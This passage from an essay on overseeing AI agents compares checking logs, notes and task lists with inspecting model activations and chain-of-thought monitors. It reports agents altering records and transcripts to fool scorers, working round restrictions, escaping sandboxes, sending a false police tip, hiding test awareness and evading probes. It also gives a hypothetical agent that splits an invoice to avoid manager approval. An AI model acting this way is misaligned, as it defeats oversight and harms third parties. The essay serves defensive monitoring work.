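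Other models that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the larger projects. All these models date from 2025, so the rates are more useful as evidence of the problem than as estimates for current agents.

### Task lists that the agent can edit

An agent that alters a record may intend to improve it. The first officer in Melbourne thought he was fixing a copying mistake when he changed the weight on the flight plan. Agents can make similar changes to the task lists they maintain, because the permission they need to mark a feature as finished also lets them delete the feature or weaken its description.

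The format of the list seems to matter. Anthropic's agents overwrote JSON less often than Markdown (ordinary text with headings and bullet points), though the engineers gave no rates for either format. A plausible reason is that each JSON entry has fixed fields, so an agent can change one value and leave the rest alone, whereas it may treat a page of Markdown as prose to revise. If so, a model that edits more freely might overwrite JSON more often.

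JSON also allows a check that doesn't depend on the model's habits. A simple program can compare the old list with the new one and reject any edit that changes more than the status field. The overseer then knows that every original feature is still listed with its original description. The agent can still mark a feature such as user management as "passing" when it isn't, so the harness should set the status field from the test results wherever possible.

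Anthropic has described simulated cases in which agents altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript. An agent that does this may be pursuing an aim of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation, rather than trying to tidy up. These case studies show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

An overseer can guard against careless and deliberate changes in much the same way, by keeping earlier versions where the agent can't reach them. After finding a change, the overseer may need only to give a careless agent a better format, but if the agent hid the change on purpose, the overseer has to reconsider everything else the agent recorded.

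### Routes that nobody ruled out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool that fetches web pages

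Anthropic considers the cases it has found much less severe than the security incidents, with minimal effects on the world. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip about a person it claimed to remember seeing. The instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic noted the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

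The tip may also have been a reinterpretation. A programmer would probably take a "destructive" submission to mean one that deletes or damages data, but a detective might well apply the word to an invented witness, which could waste days of an investigation. The instructions either did not cover the action or covered it under a word that the model interpreted more narrowly. An overseer who read the instructions beforehand might also have missed the problem, because most people wouldn't think to prohibit false evidence in a murder case.

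Haiku sent the tip through the police website on 18 July. The website marked it as spam, nobody forwarded it to investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October. The website held a record of the action throughout. A workaround often leaves the evidence intact, so an overseer can find it by searching for unexpected effects as well as violations of the listed rules.

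Adding the rule "don't submit forms" would prevent a repeat, but it would also stop an agent from searching a library catalogue. Anthropic instead switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This covers forms, fees and link shorteners without a separate rule for each. It suits evaluations better than ordinary work, where many agents need the internet.

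Newer figures for workarounds than those in *ImpossibleBench* come from security exercises and aren't comparable with it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic also built a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody can tell from these runs how often they would act the same way in a real system.

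### Records an agent writes about itself

An agent's notes about its own work combine several of these problems. The agent decides what "finished" means, records that the feature is finished, and may later rely on that entry without checking it. In the web-application experiments at Anthropic, agents praised their own work most in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of what it had just produced.

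Repeated rewriting can add further errors. Suppose the notes state that login works "for administrators only", and each daily revision has a 5% chance of dropping the last three words. The chance that they survive fourteen revisions is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, or about one in two.

If each revision starts from the original session log instead of yesterday's notes, an omission on Monday needn't carry over to Tuesday. The 5% figure is invented, but any steady rate of loss accumulates this way.

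*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps the original records. The agent groups and summarises what it has learned in separate documents, where each statement has a date and a link to the records behind it. Before an edit is accepted, ordinary software checks that the original records are unchanged, that the document has the right structure, and that every link points to something that exists. If the edit fails these checks, the old version stays in place.

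These checks can't establish that a statement is true. Suppose an agent writes "user management passes" and links it to the log entry for Tuesday's test run. The software accepts the edit because the link works and the date is correct, even if the log entry shows that the test failed. The agent could also leave the failure out of its summary without breaking any link. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't guarantee that a memory is correct or complete. An optional step addresses some omissions by checking whether the memory contains the answer to a question about a recent event and having the agent repair the memory if it doesn't.

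The original records also helped the agent. On questions about long conversations, its accuracy fell from 89% with both the originals and its organised documents to 80% with only the organised documents, and to 86% with only the originals. For an overseer, the links are the most useful part because a person who doubts a statement can go straight to its source, though somebody still has to follow them.

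An agent's memory can make it less safe even when everything in it is true. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that agents with experience only from harmless tasks became less safe when they later faced dangerous ones. Their explanation is that such experience consists of examples of carrying out requests, which strengthens the tendency to act instead of refusing. Adding experience of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

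Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that safety could deteriorate as memory accumulated. They also found agents introducing security weaknesses when making and reusing tools. These risks also affected agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An overseer who reads such a memory one entry at a time may find nothing to correct. Each entry records that a user asked for something reasonable and the agent did it. The harm comes from having hundreds of these entries and few examples of refusal. To detect this, the overseer has to test the memory as a whole, for instance by giving the agent the same risky requests every few weeks, once with its memory and once with an empty one, and comparing how often it refuses.

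## What inspecting the model adds, and how to choose between the two

An agent may refuse a risky request because it recognises the request as a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers tested the model in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. The model behaved well in all of them, but in more than 80 its output also expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The transcripts therefore couldn't show how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

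The researchers looked for the answer in the activations. They picked out directions, or patterns of numbers, that seemed to correspond to the suspicion. Some came from comparing two sentences:

v = h("The following is a fictional scenario") − h("The following is a real scenario")

While the model worked through the scenarios again, software replaced its activations h with h − αv, where v is the direction of the push and α sets its strength. This technique is called steering. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the steered model mentioned tests less often and, with some directions, misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

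In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) count this as a success for interpretability, the study of models' internals. They think the model recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's milder reading is that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The steering results fit both accounts.

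The size of the effect is also uncertain. Most settings gave misbehavior rates between 0 and 5%, and a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 scenarios without misbehaving (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which had misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

### Questions that the files leave open

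A log may not show how a model understood its instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins during security exercises partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model whose motivated reasoning led it to conclude that a company is fictional can leave the same commands in the log as a model that correctly concludes the company is real and attacks it anyway. Clearer evidence that the company is real might stop the first model but not the second. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) notes that investigations of such behavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

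An agent's notes raise a similar difficulty. An agent that writes "Supplier confirmed the price" may believe it, be guessing, or have evidence against it. The overseer can ask the supplier whether the note is true, but the answer won't show whether the agent believed it. This matters because an agent that knowingly wrote one false note may have written others.

Predicting what an agent would do where no instruction or constraint applies is harder still. Nobody can yet tell from a model's activations how it will behave in the future, so overseers have to put it in new situations and watch, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic notes that the model ran in those tests without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its generally released models. Inspecting a model's internals can help overseers judge whether such results will carry over to ordinary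 work.

Inspecting the model can also reveal an ability that a test misses. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, then check that it fails questions on the subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined openly available models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

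### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's interpretability team used to spend most of its effort on breaking a model into understandable components and explaining how they work together, but a complete account has proved difficult. According to Lindsey, the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving easier. Nanda and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. In a passage that Henry quotes, they wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents in complex environments.

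Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such translator:

1. Software records an activation h while the model is working.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, turns h into a description in ordinary words.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Its attempt is ĥ.
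4. Training rewards the two models when ĥ is close to h.

The reconstructor can succeed only if the description contains information about h. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they mentioned a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the context. The descriptions also revealed cases during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

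However, the training does not reward descriptions for being true, and a phrase might help the reconstructor for reasons unrelated to its ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings in other ways, such as by varying the prompt. The translator is also not a fully independent check. The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under examination, so they may share its blind spots.

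Other tools give less detail. One, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), lists concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Researchers average these tables over many tokens to get a fixed conversion from a layer's activations to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

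A probe is a still simpler tool, a small classifier that checks the activations for one thing, such as a concept related to deception. Shone and Dunlap found that even single neurons, chosen without labelled examples, generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers.

A detector that works in the laboratory may fail elsewhere. Henry mentions a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset. Henry cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues, who drove a probe's recall (the share of real cases it catches) to zero. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which a deployed agent doesn't normally have.

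Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. These methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence, but they can help catch problems that someone reading only the model's outputs would miss.

### How much present monitoring can bear

Companies combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages of internal monitoring: probes on activations, a model that reviews what happened, an agent that investigates, further automated investigation, and human review.

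An investigation can involve hundreds of millions of transcripts. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 and found three incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's later search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as severe. The transcripts had contained evidence of all four incidents, so the failure was in the first search.

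Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe doesn't rest mainly on monitoring. The first of several claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without detection. The report calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report considers catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's overall rating of this risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

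METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or training. But they called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

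The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. If the reviewers are right that the models are safe mostly because of what they can't do, safety will depend more on monitoring as models become more capable, and METR doesn't yet consider monitoring strong enough for that.

### What a view of the model alone would miss

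Even a perfect translation of activations would cover only what the model represents during one call. An agent that works for weeks keeps much of its plan in files, and it may spread the work over many sessions or many copies of the model. One session might collect the names of a company's suppliers, another might write a program that changes payment details, and a third might run that program because the task list includes that step. Each part would look harmless, and the model would not need to represent the whole plan in any one session.

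Likewise, a scan of one sailor's brain on Hutchins's ship wouldn't reveal the position that the team worked out together. A model with many files may also come to represent less of the work internally. If its activations translate as "follow the plan in the project folder", the overseer has to open the folder to learn the plan.

A partial answer to this objection is that a model usually has to read information from a file into its context window before acting on it, and reading it produces activations. A monitor that covered every call would therefore pick up most of the pieces. To combine them, it would still need the files and logs that connect one session with the next.

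### When the reasoning has to be written down

The chain of thought lies between artifacts and internals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), calls it a "unique opportunity" for safety because overseers can search it for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the chain of thought's usefulness may be fragile. That usefulness depends largely on whether the model could have done the reasoning without writing it down.

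A typical language model computes each token by passing numbers through its layers in order. A result from layer 30 can affect layer 31, for the current token or a later one, but it can reach layer 5 only through the text the model writes. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each depending on the last, the model can take without writing.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 40 layers and needs two of them for each dependent step. It can take 40 / 2 = 20 steps without writing anything, so a problem with 15 dependent steps requires no written reasoning. A problem with 100 dependent steps takes five stretches of 20, so the model must pass at least four intermediate results through the text.

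Models often write out more reasoning than they need to, but training can change this habit. Even reasoning that a model has to write down may be hard to read, because the model could abbreviate it or express it in misleading words. Developers can make this worse by penalising reasoning that looks suspicious, since the model may learn to leave out the suspicious words but continue the behaviour. They could also build a model that feeds its activations straight back to its early layers, which would remove the need to reason in text. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how such training and design decisions affect monitoring.

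The newest measurements suggest that models need to write out less of their reasoning than before. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These comparisons show a trend toward less monitorable reasoning, but they don't establish how much misconduct a monitor that reads the text would miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions and outputs as well as other available evidence. It describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade.

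Reading the chain of thought can still be valuable. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later judged that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The same incident shows how an investigation can suffer when it has little to examine besides written reasoning. According to Henry, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete those transcripts because they wrongly believed a scoring program would read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule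 out having missed better ones. The investigators couldn't question the main model either, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it.

Henry considers it impractical to record everything a model computes, but an investigator may not need such a recording. A company that keeps the weights and the exact text the model processed can run the text again and get nearly the same activations. The harness has to store that text where the agent can't reach it, because an altered transcript would produce the wrong activations.

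### Five conditions for relying on an artifact

The four premises of the case for artifacts concern an agent's work as a whole. For a single log, file or setting, an overseer can ask whether five conditions hold:

1. The information has to pass through the artifact.
2. The agent can't alter it.
3. The agent's action depends on it.
4. A mechanism or a settled practice fixes its meaning.
5. An independent source can contradict it.

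Few artifacts meet all of them, and each failure calls for a different repair.

When information can take another route, the overseer can try to close it. For example, a harness might refuse any payment that has no entry in the payment file. This works for facts and requests but works badly for reasons, because an agent that has to fill in a "reason" field will write something, which may not be its real reason. An overseer who needs the real reason should look first at the chain of thought, particularly if the reasoning was long, and then at the activations.

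If the agent can alter an artifact, the fix is usually easy and doesn't require interpretability. The operator can move the artifact out of the agent's reach, or let the agent edit it while other software keeps every earlier version.

An overseer can test whether an agent's behavior depends on a file by changing the file's contents and running the session again. If an instruction has too little effect, the overseer should replace it with a constraint, provided a constraint can express the rule. Otherwise a person has to approve the actions the rule covers, or the developer has to retrain the model. For a session log, it is enough that the agent can't act without producing an entry.

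When a rule is unclear, a person needs to decide what it means before the work starts. The person can build that decision into software, or give the agent a dozen borderline cases and compare its answers with those of the manager who wrote the rule. If the agent answers them all correctly but later does something the manager never intended, translated activations might show how it understood the rule when it acted.

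The last condition protects the overseer from records that agree because they share a source. The overseer can usually check a statement about the world against another source, such as a bank statement, a fresh test run or a phone call, but there may be no source outside the model for a statement about the agent's own reasons. In that case the model's internals are the closest thing to an independent source, although today's translators of those internals begin as copies of the model they examine.

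A business that rents its model can ask the vendor to inspect the model's internals after an incident, but it shouldn't give an agent powers that are safe only if someone reads the activations in time to prevent harm.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers for six weeks. The company requires the finance manager's approval for payments above 10,000. Its payment software adds each transfer to a log, which the agent can read but can't change. The agent also keeps its own notes file. The bank blocks any single transfer above 10,000 until the manager approves it in an app that the agent can't use.

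| Condition | Payment log | Notes file | Bank limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information passes through it | Yes, for every transfer | Only what the agent chooses to write | Yes, for every transfer |
| Agent can't alter it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Action depends on it | No, but each entry depends on a transfer | Uncertain until somebody tests it | Yes |
| Meaning is fixed | Yes: date, amount and account | Partly | Yes for a transfer, but not for an invoice |
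| Independent source | Bank statement | Payment log, emails, suppliers | A trial transfer of 10,001 |

In the first week, the manager tells the agent that a supplier has delivered damaged goods and that the supplier's invoice for 4,000 must wait. The agent writes this in its notes, yet it pays the invoice in the fourth week. The bank limit doesn't apply to such a small sum, but anyone who compares the payment log with the notes will find the mistake.

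The session log can show whether the agent opened its notes before paying. If the agent didn't, the harness should load them automatically. If it did, the stored text of the context window will show whether the warning was still there when the agent paid or compaction had removed it.

If the agent still had the warning, the company can rerun the session in a test system, perhaps 50 times with the warning and 50 times without it. Similar payment rates would mean the warning has little effect. The vendor could also run the original text through the model and translate the activations from just before the payment into a written description. If the description includes the hold, that would suggest the model registered the warning and paid anyway. If it doesn't, that would be weaker evidence that the model missed the warning, because the translator may leave things out. Whatever the cause, the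 company can prevent a repeat by marking disputed invoices in the payment software, which then blocks their payment.

In the third week, another supplier sends an invoice for 12,000, and the agent pays it as two transfers of 6,000. Both are within the bank's limit. The payment log lists both transfers under the same invoice number, so a short program that adds up the transfers for each invoice will show that the agent paid 12,000 without the manager's approval. If the agent had used two invoice numbers, the program would miss the problem, and the company would have to compare its log with the supplier's statement.

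The log doesn't show why the agent split the payment. The supplier may have agreed to instalments, the agent may have understood "payments" to mean single transfers, or it may have been avoiding the manager. The chain of thought might include the reason, but halving 12,000 and comparing the result with 10,000 takes so few steps that a capable model can do it without writing anything. The agent could therefore have been avoiding the manager even if nothing in its chain of thought suggests it.

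An experiment can narrow the possibilities. If the agent splits the invoice in 40 of 50 test runs with a limit of 10,000 and in none with a limit of 15,000, the limit is causing the split. The company can then add to the rule that all transfers for one invoice count as one payment. If the agent stops splitting, it had probably taken the old rule literally. If it continues, translated activations could help to show whether it overlooked the new sentence or understood it and tried to get around it. The company can have its software apply the limit to whole invoices in the meantime, but it needs the answer to decide whether to trust the agent with other rules that no software enforces.

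The altered note is a different problem. In the second week, the agent's notes list a supplier's bank account ending in 417. By the fifth week, the entry ends in 902, and the agent sends 7,500 to that account. The bank limit doesn't apply to this payment, and the payment log matches the notes only because the agent copied the account number from its notes into the payment software.

An earlier version of the notes, stored where the agent can't edit it, shows what changed and in which session. The log of that session shows that the agent had just read an email, apparently from the supplier, announcing a new account. Somebody should now call the supplier at the number in the original contract, not the one in the email. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the company has probably paid a fraudster.

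Inspecting the model during the fifth-week payment would probably reveal nothing wrong. It would show an agent trying to pay a genuine bill to account 902, which it believes is the right account because of the false information in the notes. Activations from the earlier session might show whether the model found the email suspicious, which would be useful to its developer, but they couldn't establish who owns the account. The company can prevent such payments by having its payment software accept only accounts that a person has verified.

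The case would be more serious if the session log showed no email and no other source for the new number. The agent might have made a copying error, or it might have changed the account for a purpose it never wrote down. The company should then stop the agent and ask the vendor to examine the model's internals. The vendor can do this properly only if it still has the weights and somebody has kept the exact text of the session in which the agent changed the note.
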